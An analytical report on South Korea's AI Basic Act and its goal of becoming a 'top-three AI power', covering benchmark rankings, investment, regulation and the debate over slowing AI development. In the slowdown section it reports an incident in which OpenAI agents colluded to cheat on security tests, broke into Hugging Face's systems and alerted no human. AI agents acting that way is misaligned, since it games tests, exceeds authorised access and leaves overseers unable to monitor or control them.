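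The Act has given this kind of support a clearer legal basis since January 2026. Article 13 allows the state to fund AI research, Article 15 covers training data, and AI models are one of the 12 fields in the master plan. None of these requires the ministry to run a competition between model developers or to continue the current one.

The frontier project depends even less on the Act. Its 4.7 trillion won was to come through the new Future Fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). The Assembly passed a separate law for the fund on 2 December, along with the budget, as 이데일리's *[속보]'역대 최대' 825조 내년도 예산안 국회 본회의 통과* (2026) shows. If the Assembly had rejected the fund, the ministry would have had to find the money elsewhere, and the AI Basic Act would not have obliged anyone to provide it.

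## What "top-three AI power" means and where Korea stands

Officials have used "top-three AI power" in at least three ways and given three different dates for reaching it. Korea already ranks third by the strength of its best AI model and by the number of notable models it produces. But it is well behind the leaders on both measures, and it ranks tenth or lower on several broader ones, such as how many people use AI.

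### Three dates and three meanings

The goal predates the AI Basic Act. Under President Yoon Suk-yeol, officials called it "AI G3", by analogy with groups of leading countries such as the G7. In September 2024, at the first meeting of what is now the Strategy Council, the government said Korea would be one of the top three by 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*.

Lee Jae-myung then made the top-three goal the first pledge of his 2025 presidential campaign. A year after Lee took office, 윤 wrote that the goal had looked somewhat reckless at the start of the term because Korea had neither the infrastructure nor the technology. On 25 June 2025 Bae Kyung-hoon, Lee's nominee for science minister, said he wanted to reach the goal within two to three years, which meant 2027 or 2028. He also said Korea should first define "top three", because even in third place it would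 be far behind the United States and China (The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee*).

As minister, Bae told journalists that September that he took "top three" to mean reaching a level similar to the two leaders, rather than settling for 5 to 10% of the market while they held the rest. He estimated that Korea's technology was about 1.3 years behind America's in 2023 and wanted to cut the gap to half a year by 2030, according to Bizhankook's *Minister of Science and ICT Bae Kyung-hoon*.

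The target date slipped by at least two years in eleven weeks, but the goal also became much harder. Korea could come third just because France or Canada fell behind, whereas getting within half a year of the United States requires improving faster than American companies do.

A third meaning is leading in a chosen field. The Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology (PACST) planned to reach "AI G3" through AI chips, AI that runs on phones and other devices, and digital services. Its undated strategy must be from 2024 or earlier, because it calls for the AI Basic Act to be enacted. The preferred field has since changed to physical AI, where Bae saw an opening for Korea. The master plan aims for first place in both physical AI and manufacturing by 2030.

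Korea can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others, which makes it easy to claim progress. In May 2026 the ministry pointed out that Korea had come third in major global assessments. This was true of two rankings, but it didn't show that Korea was any closer to meeting the definition Bae had given eight months earlier.

### The "clear third" of August 2026

The best evidence for third place comes from the Artificial Analysis index, which the ministry also used to judge the Korean teams. The August 2026 version had nine tests. Edaily names six, including office and banking tasks, scientific programming, and exam questions written to be extremely hard.

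On 26 August Artificial Analysis called Korea a clear third behind the United States and China. Kim's *AAII* (2026) gives scores of 47 for Motif 3, 42 for Upstage's Solar Pro 4, 35 for SK Telecom's A.X K2 and 31 for LG's K-EXAONE 2.0. Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 were the two best models from outside the United States and China. The likeliest challengers to Korea were Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and developers in the United Arab Emirates, all of which appear in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

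The leaders were further ahead. An American model from Anthropic scored 63, according to Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026). Nine days before the Korean announcement, Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 53. China's best score may have been higher, because Willison didn't list every Chinese model.

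Korea was therefore at least 16 points behind the United States, at least six behind China and at least five ahead of everyone else. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) write in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that a gap of ten points or more has almost always meant a step change in what a model can do. By that rule, Korea was more than a full step behind the United States and possibly less than one behind China.

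Qwen 3.8, the Chinese model in Willison's title, beat every Korean model even though it has only 27 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer. Motif 3 has 314 billion, although it uses only 13 billion of them at a time.

Korea does better if the comparison covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ha Jung-woo said Korea had overtaken the United States to rank second in this category. Kan and colleagues agree that Motif 3 was the best open model from outside China, ahead of one from Nvidia. Korea's standing in open models matters to users such as a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers, but it is weak evidence of national ability because American companies keep their strongest models closed.

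Kan and colleagues also put Motif ten points ahead of Upstage, twice the gap in Kim's figures. They were probably referring to the model Upstage entered in the government's competition. The ministry's published average for the four teams implies that this model scored about 38.

The August result is fragile for two reasons. First, Motif lost its government support that month, and Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave Korea to find money and computing power. Without Motif, Korea would still have ranked third, but its best score would have been 42. Second, Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its index. By December it had dropped or updated all six that Edaily named, so August and December scores can't be compared directly.

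Artificial Analysis now also compares countries on a "Progress Index", which uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring. The method estimates a model's general ability from its results on many tests of varying difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they weren't given all the same tests. This should make it easier to see whether Korea is catching up or just keeping its place.

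### Counting notable models

Stanford University's yearly AI Index counts the "notable" models that each country releases, using a list compiled by the research group Epoch AI. A model can qualify if it advances the state of the art, is highly cited, is widely used or is historically important.

The 2025 count was 50 models for the United States, 30 for China, five for Korea, and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom (The Korea Times). Korea rose from fourth place to third, but the increase in its count was more impressive, since the previous edition had included only one Korean model, EXAONE 3.5, which Bae developed at LG.

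With numbers this small, one company's decision to release two models instead of one can change a country's rank. The count also gives every listed model equal weight. Of the 88 models from these six countries, the United States and China produced 91% and Korea under 6%. Korea's share of notable models is at the bottom of the 5 to 10% range that Bae refused to settle for, though he was talking about market share.

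In May 2026 Bae mentioned eight notable Korean models. He may have included models released or added to the list after Stanford's count, but Korea's third-place ranking is based on five.

Officials also describe this result as third place in the AI Index, which isn't quite right. Sha Sajadieh, who leads the index, told 김 in September that it doesn't rank countries overall and that a country's place depends on the indicator chosen. She put Korea in the leading group because of its patents, chips, robotics and training of specialists, but said its models had not reached the top of the benchmarks her team follows.

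Korea's rank in AI patents depends on whether they are counted per person or in total. Korea ranks first in the world with 14.31 AI patents per 100,000 people, compared with 6.95 in China and 4.68 in the United States. Multiplying these rates by population gives roughly 7,400 patents for Korea, 16,000 for the United States and 98,000 for China.

### Rankings of whole countries

Composite rankings combine indicators such as research spending, infrastructure, skills and regulation. IMD, a Swiss business school, ranked Korea 10th of 70 countries for digital and AI competitiveness in November 2026, up eight places in a year, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (2026). The United States came first, Singapore second, China seventh and Japan 19th.

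The science ministry credited the rise to government policy and the country's resilience. Korea ranked third for technology and infrastructure and third for efficiency, but 27th for governance, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Climbs to 10th in 2026 IMD World Digital and AI* (2026). Its efficiency rank rose from 13th in a single year. Countries rarely change that fast, so some of the movement may come from how IMD compiles the ranking.

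The IMD ranking, which places Singapore second and China seventh, also favors well-run digital economies of any size. That differs from what the government means by an AI power. If Korea ranked third, it would be a good place to do business with AI, but it might be no closer to building a leading model.

Boston Consulting Group sorts countries into groups by AI readiness. *한국, 미국·중국·영국 등 6개국과 'AI 준비도' 최상위 평가* (박, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it put Korea in the top group for the first time, along with six other countries, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Japan. Because the top group has seven members, it doesn't show which country is third.

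Seoul also placed third among 57 cities in a ranking by the newspaper The Observer, behind San Francisco and New York, and first for putting AI to use (Jhoo, 2026, *Seoul claims top spot in global AI adoption*). But Seoul has an unusually large share of Korea's companies and universities, so its ranking is weak evidence about AI in Gwangju or Gangwon.

### Money, chips and people

Korea does much worse on private investment. Stanford's 2025 AI Index ranks it 11th by the money AI companies raised from private investors in 2024, with about 1.3 billion dollars, compared with 109 billion in the United States. This measure understates Korea's AI investment because it leaves out what companies like Samsung and SK spend from their own profits. Startups can't draw on those profits, though, and Motif had raised only 17 million dollars by September 2026, according to Kan and colleagues.

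There is no agreed way to rank countries by computing capacity. A ranking could count the chips inside a country, the chips its companies own or the chips its developers can use, and Korea's position would differ depending on the measure. The 8.4 gigawatts of data centres planned by 2029 would be very large for a country of its size. But Kan and colleagues expect the operators to sell much of this capacity to OpenAI or Anthropic, in which case American companies would be training their models in Korean data centres.

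The government's view of how much computing power a top-three AI power needs has grown quickly. The Yoon government planned for the equivalent of 30,000 H100 GPUs. A year later, Bae said that even 50,000 GPUs were too few and spoke of 200,000 by 2030. The state had about 13,000 GPUs in June 2026.

Korea is strong in memory chips but weak in AI processors. SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the memory that AI processors need, but Kan and colleagues judge the Korean processor designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI to be well behind Nvidia and AMD in scale, software and availability.

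Korea also loses more AI specialists than it attracts. In 2024 the net loss was 0.36 for every 10,000 people, which placed Korea 35th among the 38 OECD countries, according to the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The United States gained 1.07 and Germany 2.13. The figures come from LinkedIn profiles. Many Koreans don't use LinkedIn unless they want to work abroad, so the true loss may be smaller, but the error would have to be large for Korea to belong in the top three.

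### Who uses AI

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates that 40.6% of Koreans aged 15 to 64 used AI products in the second quarter of 2026, ranking the country 12th in the world (Nam, 2026, *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore (64.3%), Ireland and France. The world average was 18.8%.

Korea's share had risen by 15 percentage points in a year, and its increase was the largest of any major economy for three quarters in a row. At that pace, Korea would need more than two years to catch up with the UAE, even if the UAE's share stayed the same. The estimate counts a student who asks a chatbot one question the same as an engineer who works with AI all day.

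For smaller firms, the evidence is older: the 12th place that the Ministry of SMEs and Startups wanted to improve on in February 2025.

Factories are the exception, with 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, the highest density in the world, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026). Korea ranks fourth for new installations, with 30,600 in a year. These figures show that Korean manufacturers are used to automation, but most industrial robots repeat movements programmed in advance, so a country could have the most robots and very little physical AI. Sajadieh says the AI Index can't yet separate countries well on AI combined with hardware, and she plans to add indicators for it. For now, it is unclear whether Korea leads in physical AI, the field it has chosen.

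### The results together

| Measure | Date | Korea's place | Korea's result | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the best model | August 2026 | 3rd | 47 | US at least 63, China at least 53, next country at most 42 |
| Best open-weight model | August 2026 | 2nd | 47 | China ahead, US behind |
| Notable models | Released in 2025 | 3rd | 5 | US 50, China 30, three countries with 1 |
| AI patents per 100,000 people | Published April 2026 | 1st | 14.31 | Luxembourg 12.25, China 6.95, US 4.68 |
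| Digital and AI competitiveness | November 2026 | 10th of 70 | – | US 1st, Singapore 2nd, China 7th, Japan 19th |
| Private investment in AI companies | 2024 | 11th | 1.3 billion dollars | US 109 billion |
| Computing capacity | June 2026 | No agreed ranking | About 13,000 state GPUs | – |
| Net movement of AI specialists | 2024 | 35th of 38 | −0.36 per 10,000 people | Germany +2.13, US +1.07 |
| Use by the public | April–June 2026 | 12th | 40.6% | UAE 73.3%, Singapore 64.3% |
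| Use by smaller firms | February 2025 | 12th | – | – |
| Robots per 10,000 factory workers | Published November 2026 | 1st | 1,220 | – |

Korea does best on what its engineers and large manufacturers produce, and worst on investing in young companies and keeping specialists. These weaknesses should worry a government that wants to stay third in AI models, because the two best Korean models of August 2026 came from startups.

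### Three hard cases

Some imaginary countries help to show how much the three meanings differ.

| Country | Third in a ranking? | Close to the leaders? | Leading in a chosen field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third in models, far behind the second | Yes | No | Only if it has some other strength |
| Third in chips, weak in models | Only in a ranking of chips | No | Possibly, if it chose chips |
| Uses foreign AI more than anyone | Only in a ranking of use | No | Only if use itself counts as a field |

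The first country is roughly where Korea was in August 2026, although "far behind" describes Korea's gap with the United States better than its gap with China. An official could fairly announce that such a country had reached the top three, but it would not meet Bae's own definition.

The second country resembles Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but has no leading model. Few people would call Taiwan the third AI power, yet Nvidia depends on it far more than on any Korean model developer. Ha seems to mean this kind of importance when he talks about making Korea an irreplaceable part of the global AI supply chain. Memory chips arguably give Korea that position already, and did before the government had an AI strategy.

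Singapore comes close to being the third country. Its people use AI more than almost anyone else and IMD ranks it second in the world, but it has no model near the top, so it counts as "top three" only under the loosest reading. Still, its workers may be gaining more from AI than Korea's are. Bae said in September 2025 that he wanted AI to help restore Korea's potential growth rate to 3%. That depends on how widely people and companies use AI, regardless of who built it.

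Of the three meanings, closeness to the leaders is the most useful as a goal, because it would be clear if Korea failed to reach it. To make Bae's half-year target easy to check, the ministry could take the best Korean model's score each year, find when an American model first reached that score on the same tests, and publish the time gap. Leading in a chosen field is the second most useful goal, provided that the government names the field in advance. Otherwise, it could wait for the results and pick a field in which Korea was already ahead.

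### Is third place enough?

On 25 August 2026, Bae told the Cabinet that Korea had secured a position among the top three AI powers. But the next day, after Artificial Analysis published its comparison, he said third place was no reason to be satisfied. He said Korea had to develop better models and turn AI into tools that industry and the public really use (Money Today).

Both statements make sense if the first is about rank and the second about closeness and use. Lim Moon-young, a Democratic Party lawmaker and former vice chair of the Strategy Council, made a similar distinction. He welcomed the result but said it gave only a partial view. He said Korea was only beginning to connect AI with manufacturing and to make people feel the benefits in daily life.

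Like the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo, Sajadieh doubts that Korea should try to close the gap in general-purpose models. She advises the country to combine its software and chip skills in specialised models for manufacturing, defence, science and public services. This approach fits the chosen-field meaning of "top three". It would be cheaper than chasing the leaders, and Korea could succeed at it even if the gap in Bae's definition grew.

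### Can a country that is catching up slow down?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow development of the most capable models so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed or doubted it, according to Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob.

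Bae replied four days later that Korea could not afford to slow down. He wrote that a country already ahead can adjust its speed, but that slowing down while trying to catch up and create new markets is completely different. He expected countries without the most advanced AI to fall behind in industry, the economy and security as well as in technology. He said AI needed "speed responsibility", with a foot firmly on the accelerator for research and industrial use, and brakes that work when there is danger (안). He promised that Korea would go faster, but also more safely (凤凰网).

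Many in Korea shared his suspicion of the proposal. *"왜 하필 지금?"···앞서 달리는 AI 빅4의 수상한 '속도조절론'* (이, 2026) reports the doubt that the leading companies may find it easier to protect their lead if they all slow down together. At a Strategy Council seminar on 1 October, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that slowing down in Korea would make the gap permanent and deepen the country's dependence on foreign companies. He argued that Korea should first obtain AI that can improve itself, and only then consider limits in line with the rest of the world (서).

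People who want a slower pace are worried about that kind of AI. *Why AI needs more time* (McKinney and Haggard, 2026) made their case to Korean readers two weeks after Bae's post, though not in direct reply to him. It describes a July incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on security tests, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and worked out how to cheat. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and none alerted a human. McKinney and Haggard fear that if models like these help build their successors, the faults will grow until people can no longer monitor or control them.

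Bae's argument doesn't resolve this. He is right that slowing down would hurt Korea more than the United States, but an AI system that escapes control is just as dangerous if a country in third place built it. His distinction between leaders and followers is also less helpful than it sounds, because the leader can use the same reasoning. No country will slow down if each may keep going until it has no rival to worry about. President Trump, for example, opposes a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae* (2026).

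On the other hand, a pause by Korea alone would have achieved very little in 2026. Its best models were well below the level that alarmed Amodei, and other countries would have carried on. That will change if the government's frontier project succeeds. Korea would also gain from a slowdown that applied only to the leading companies, since it would have more time to catch up. Bae could therefore have supported such a slowdown without promising to slow down at home.

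Some Korean experts take a position in between, as 김 (2026) reports in *"200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까*. Research would continue at full speed, and stricter safeguards would begin when a company releases a model or lets it act on people's behalf. This suits ordinary products well, but it would not have affected the July incident, which began during testing, before any release.

It also needs rules that fit the most capable models. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, told the October seminar that Korea doesn't have them. He said the existing categories, high-impact AI and models above a computing threshold, can't adequately cover systems that are so general and unpredictable. If he is right, Korea doesn't yet have the safeguards Bae promised.

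How fast Korea needs to move depends partly on its goal. To stay third, it only has to keep ahead of countries such as France, Canada and the UAE. It led them by at least five points in August 2026, and it could give up some of that lead to test more carefully. Bae's chosen goal, getting within half a year of the United States by 2030, leaves much less room for delay.

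## Whether the law is the foundation of the goal

Around the launch of the AI Basic Act, Bae Kyung-hoon told a press conference that the law would provide a "critical institutional foundation" for Korea's ambition to become a top-three AI power. The Standard's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* reprints the Reuters report of his remark from 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. On 12 November 2025, Bae had already called the draft enforcement decree the "institutional cornerstone" of a top-three position, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

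His predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, spoke in similar terms on 26 December 2024, the day the Assembly passed the Act. ComplexDiscovery's *South Korea's AI Framework Act* quotes an English version of his remarks, in which he called the Act a "crucial milestone" on the way to the top three. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release (2024), Yoo said the Act would remove uncertainty for companies and encourage large public and private investment. He added that the law was only a beginning, and that the decree, the support policies and the national computing infrastructure still had to follow.

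Both ministers were praising a law that their own ministry administers, so their word alone is weak evidence. "Foundation" is also a vague term. It could mean that Korea can't reach the goal without the Act, or only that the Act makes existing policies more stable. Either way, the claim depends on four premises:

1. The Act gives the state authority that it lacked before.
2. The Act makes ministries work together.
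3. Legal certainty encourages companies to invest.
4. The duties on companies don't undo the support.

### Did the state need the Act?

Most of the policies that matter for the top-three goal began before the Act took effect.

| Policy | Start | What the Act added |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential AI council | September 2024 | A basis in statute |
| State purchases of GPUs | 2025 | Nothing essential |
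| Independent model project | June 2025 | A clearer legal basis for research and data support |
| Much larger AI budget | Proposal for 2026, made in 2025 | A duty to look for steady funding |
| Master plan | September 2025 (direction), February 2026 (final text) | A duty to have a plan and renew it every three years |
| Priority for AI in public purchasing | July 2026 | The duty itself, and protection for officials |
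| AI startup investment through the Fund of Funds | July 2026 | The power to request it |
| Sharing of training data from government projects | April 2027 | The duty itself |

The government was able to pursue its AI policy without the Act. The ministries' follow-up plan of April 2025 already covered the first 10,000 GPUs and the national computing center, and it accompanied a supplementary budget bill with about 1.8 trillion won for AI. President Lee enlarged the Council by decree that September to keep a campaign promise to lead AI policy himself, as Shin & Kim explain.

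Ministries knew from December 2024 that the Act was coming, and they probably drew up the master plan with it in mind, since the plan looks much like the one Article 6 calls for. But this doesn't show that the state lacked the authority to draw up such a plan without the Act.

The industry also still receives a lot of money through other routes. Lee mentions that the government announced a 763.2 billion won fund in early 2026 for companies in AI, chips, displays and other technology. In March the science ministry announced another 8.6 trillion won of research investment under its plan for national strategic technologies. Lee treats both as separate from the Act.

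The last three rows of the table are different because they list new powers that the Assembly created. For example, only a change in the law, not a budget or ministerial plan, could have protected officials from liability for a failed AI purchase. But these powers mostly help small suppliers and users of data. If the Assembly repealed them, the GPUs, the model project and the 2027 budget would all remain.

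The better argument for the Act is that it makes policy last. The Act has been the Council's legal basis since January 2026, and the enforcement decree repealed the earlier presidential decree on the Council, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). A future president who cared little about AI would still have to keep the Council and approve a new master plan for 2029 to 2031. But that president could neglect both, and nothing in the Act would protect the budget. The top-three goal also survived the 2025 change of government, before the Act took effect.

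### Do ministries work together?

When the first AI committee opened under President Yoon, the Office of the President expected it to play a key role in coordinating the country's capacity for innovation. The Act strengthened coordination by requiring a government-wide plan and obliging ministries to respond when the Council recommends a change in the rules. The plan's early results have mostly come from its easier tasks.

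Cooperation between ministries seems to have remained slow after the Act took effect. Six days later, on 28 January 2026, the government announced yet another cross-ministerial council, this one to spread AI through the economy (The Financial News, *Government Launches Cross-Ministerial AX Council*, 2026). In April the bill on data centres was stuck in the Assembly. The Financial News' *Korea Aims for Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that observers saw the slow pace of policy and institutional reform as an obstacle in the race. The Assembly passed the bill a month later. In a headline, Asia Business Daily welcomed the data centre law and the GPU purchases but still called collaboration between ministries slow.

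This suggests that a duty to plan together is not enough to make ministries act together quickly. It does not prove that the Council has failed, since data centres would be hard to coordinate under any law.

The number of new AI bills is a separate problem. Between the opening of the current Assembly in mid-2024 and 19 October 2026, its members and the government introduced 477 bills that mention AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. The monthly rate is about 4.7 times as high, according to the Strategy Council's figures in 김. The count exaggerates the problem, because a bill can mention AI in passing and most bills never become law. Still, a company that wants to know its future obligations has far more proposals to follow than before the Act.

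#### The framework of November 2026

The Council responded on 6 November 2026 with a "Korean AI legislative framework". It sorts AI laws into four areas: developing AI, spreading it through industry and government, keeping it safe and trustworthy, and preventing misuse. Ministries are supposed to follow four principles when they write or amend laws:

- **The Basic Act comes first.** If the Act or another existing law can deal with an issue, ministries should amend that law or its subordinate rules instead of drafting a new one.
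- **Defence and security get their own laws.** The Act doesn't cover these fields, so separate legislation is the first option there.
- **Companies should know what to expect.** Ministries should clarify existing duties before they add any.
- **Serious harm justifies speed.** If misuse of AI becomes a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws can't deal with it, the government will legislate quickly.

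The Council will help ministries use the framework and check whether they do. According to 조, Ha Jung-woo, the Council's vice chair, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public.

The government's framework is the best evidence that the Act has become a centre for AI policy. But the government adopted it more than nine months after the Act took effect, because the Act had not produced consistent lawmaking by itself. The framework is also an instruction to ministries, so any ten members of the Assembly can introduce a bill without consulting it.

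The nine amendment bills from the summer of 2026 show the limits of this approach. All nine would amend the Basic Act, in line with the framework, but they have different aims. According to 안, one would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security, and another would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work to employees. A third would relax the labelling rule for simple edits such as colour correction. Putting every change into one statute makes the rules easier to find, but lawmakers still have to agree on what the rules should be.

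### Has legal certainty brought investment?

Companies had some hope for the Act at first. In December 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* reported that the industry was interested in ending uncertainty. Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru wanted a quick vote. An unnamed industry official saw little to dispute because the law's content was so basic, but expected companies to object if follow-up policies led to regulation.

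A year later the mood was worse. *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* (Jie, 2026) reported that many companies still didn't know what the law required of them weeks before it took effect. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 AI startups said they didn't feel ready to comply. The sample is small, and a company can be unprepared for a law that turns out to cost it little. But Lim Jung-wook, who co-heads Startup Alliance, told Reuters that founders felt "a bit of resentment" at having to go first while key details remained unsettled. His colleague Jeong Joo-yeon thought vague wording would push companies towards the safest approach.

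Much of the confusion is about which AI counts as high-impact. A startup whose software ranks job applicants is clearly working in a listed field. Software that only schedules interviews may not count as high-impact, because that also depends on how serious and frequent the effects on people's rights are. The startup can ask the science ministry for a ruling. Under the November 2025 draft decree, a ruling normally takes 30 days, and the ministry can extend that once by another 30 days if it explains why in writing.

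If the answer is yes, the duties for high-impact AI apply. Under the same draft, the startup must also name the person who supervises the system, publish the main points of its plans (except trade secrets) on its website, and keep its records for five years. A startup's founder may have to do this work, which a large company can give to its legal department.

The draft also gave companies some relief. A company that takes equivalent measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, counts as having complied with the Act. If a system's developer has met its obligations, the company offering the service doesn't have to repeat the work. The ministry also promised expert advice and money towards the cost of verification, certification and impact assessments.

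#### The grace period on fines

The industry had asked for much more time. At a hearing in February 2025, Park Seong-ho of the Korea Internet Corporations Association said the promotion provisions should start first and the regulation should follow in stages, with a grace period of two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. At least one lawmaker proposed a delay until January 2029. At his confirmation hearing in July 2025, Bae himself supported changing the law to suspend the fines, according to Choonsik Yoo's *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* (2025).

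The ministry chose a milder option and will not impose fines for at least a year, although the duties have applied since January 2026. President Lee told aides on the day the Act took effect that startups needed enough support, and a ministry spokesperson said the grace period could be extended if conditions at home and abroad warranted it, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026).

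The grace period lowers the cost of mistakes by delaying fines, but it does little to reduce uncertainty about the rules. The minimum one-year period ends on 22 January 2027, and the ministry can move that date. A company deciding in December 2026 whether to build a product for hospitals would still need to know whether the product is high-impact. The ministry's support desk is more useful here. Digital Today reports that companies can use it to put questions anonymously to experts who helped write the subordinate rules.

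#### What investors responded to

Large pledges followed the December 2024 vote, including Nvidia's promise of GPUs and Samsung's five-year investment plan. The timing fits Yoo's prediction, but Samsung's chip plants depend far more on global demand for memory than on Korean AI rules.

The tender for the national computing center is a better test, because the state asked companies to invest in AI under known conditions. The Act had passed months before bids were due, yet nobody bid in May or June 2025. A consortium bid only after the government eased the terms, so investors seem to have cared most about control and risk in the project itself. Data centers in general needed a separate law to deal with slow permits.

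This doesn't rule out a smaller effect elsewhere. A hospital might buy an AI tool more readily once the supplier has clear duties, and a venture fund might then back the supplier. To test for such an effect, researchers would have to compare investment before and after January 2026 in companies the Act affects heavily and similar companies it barely affects. Because fines are suspended and key definitions are in dispute, even a careful comparison would measure the effect of a law that isn't yet fully in operation.

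### Does the regulation undo the promotion?

ITIF warned that blunt regulation could drag down the rest of the Act, because a fault in one part weakens the others. It objects to five parts of the regulation in particular:

- The definition of an AI system is so broad that it could take in ordinary software, even statistical models in a spreadsheet.
- Labels and watermarks are technically fragile. They also don't address the harms behind them, such as disinformation and stolen intellectual property.
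- The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.
- Companies with high-impact AI have to produce assessments and documents, when the state should test how well their systems perform.
- Foreign companies need a Korean representative because of their revenue or number of users, whatever the risk of their products.

ITIF would replace these rules with voluntary standards for tracing where content comes from, tests of AI systems already in use, and measurable targets that each ministry sets for its own field. It also asked for a grace period with warnings instead of fines, which is roughly what the government introduced.

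The first objection is weaker than it looks because the law's duties apply only to high-impact AI, generative AI and the largest models, so a broad definition does little harm elsewhere. A shop that forecasts sales in a spreadsheet, for example, has no duties under the law. ITIF's objection is more reasonable for simple statistical models that decide who gets a loan, but a person refused a loan has the same interest in an explanation whether the model was simple or advanced.

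ITIF's point about computation is stronger in theory than in practice, at least so far. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of data. Motif 3, the best Korean model of August 2026, uses 13 billion parameters at a time, so its developer would have needed about 1,300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is hundreds of times as much text as the ministry's large data release contained. Digital Today explains that reaching the threshold isn't enough, because a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad and serious risk to people's basic rights.

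The government's own frontier project could change this, because a developer with 10,000 next-generation GPUs could plausibly pass the threshold within months. The state would then be paying for a model subject to the Act's strictest safety duties. Those duties seem right for the most powerful model in the country, and the extra testing would cost little relative to a budget of 4.7 trillion won.

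ITIF published its analysis before the Act took effect, so its warning is a prediction. The maximum fine of 30 million won also limits the damage. Lee doubts that such penalties would mean much to a medium-sized or large company, though Reuters called them potentially hefty. For most firms, the main burdens are staff time and caution about new products, and these fall hardest on the startups that the promotion provisions are meant to help.

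#### The complaint that rights come second

According to Lee, civil society groups worry instead that the Act protects people too little, because its thresholds don't work well and companies face few consequences. Only a handful of violations can lead to a fine, and none do during the grace period. Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably leave gaps and loopholes.

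Human rights lawyers add that the Act gives individual victims little help. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. Under the Act, xAI would have to label such an image and could face a fine if it didn't, but the label wouldn't help the person in the picture. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations* had earlier predicted that the Act would have limited impact, partly because it doesn't explicitly deal with political and sexual deepfakes.

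Other Korean laws fill part of this gap. People who make sexual deepfakes to distribute them can go to prison, and the election law bans deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. But these laws punish the user and do not specify what a company must do to stop its product from making such images.

양 examined the Act from the perspective of social security. Laws on AI tend to follow either a European model, which stresses basic rights, or an American one, which stresses industry. Korea's combines the two but favours industry. For instance, it has no provisions on AI in welfare, where a faulty system could cut off a poor family's benefits. 양 wanted the decree to cover this and the Council to include representatives of the affected groups. The January 2026 amendment partly met the second request by requiring the government to consider the views of people who have difficulty using AI, according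 to Digital Today.

#### How the ministry answers

The ministry tells companies that it has kept regulation to the minimum necessary. Lee Jinsu, a director general there, assured startups in January 2026 that the Act was "focused on promoting the industry, not on regulation" and would not hinder their innovation, according to The Asia Business Daily. He pointed to the grace period and briefings for companies. The ministry has also defended its computation threshold by pointing out that it matches the figure in California's law on frontier AI and is ten times higher than the EU's.

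The ministry tells those who want more protection that labelling is a minimum safeguard against the misuse of deepfakes. It also says that the decree balances industrial growth against safety and trust. In September, Bae rejected the idea of a trade-off between speed and safety, writing that speed makes a country competitive and safety makes its progress sustainable, as 안 reports.

Some lawyers see it the same way. In the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, Alex Roberts of Linklaters said that Korea was trying to "align regulatory credibility with economic ambition". People may well use AI more if they trust it, which would benefit suppliers.

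But Lee Jinsu's assurance to startups is close to what the Act's critics say. If the law is mainly about promotion, rights groups have reason to doubt how firmly the ministry will enforce the rest of it. The same officials have to help AI companies grow and investigate them when something goes wrong.

Although they reach different conclusions, ITIF and the civil society groups both complain that companies have to document their processes while nobody checks whether the systems are safe. The unclear definition of high-impact AI is also a problem for both, since a startup may do unnecessary paperwork while a risky product escapes the rules. A longer list of worked examples for each field would help both sides and cost very little. Experts told 윤 in June that the government should tidy up the rules industry by industry, which would also help.

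Ahn Cheol-soo has called for an annual review of the Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*. This would help the rules keep up with AI, but companies would have to expect new rules every year. Reviewing the examples annually and the statute less often would be a reasonable compromise.

So far, there is little sign that the regulation has cancelled out the promotion. The budget, the model project and public purchasing all grew during the Act's first year. But that year was an easier test than the years after the grace period will be, because the ministry wasn't imposing fines and planned to investigate only extreme cases.

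### Japan and the United States

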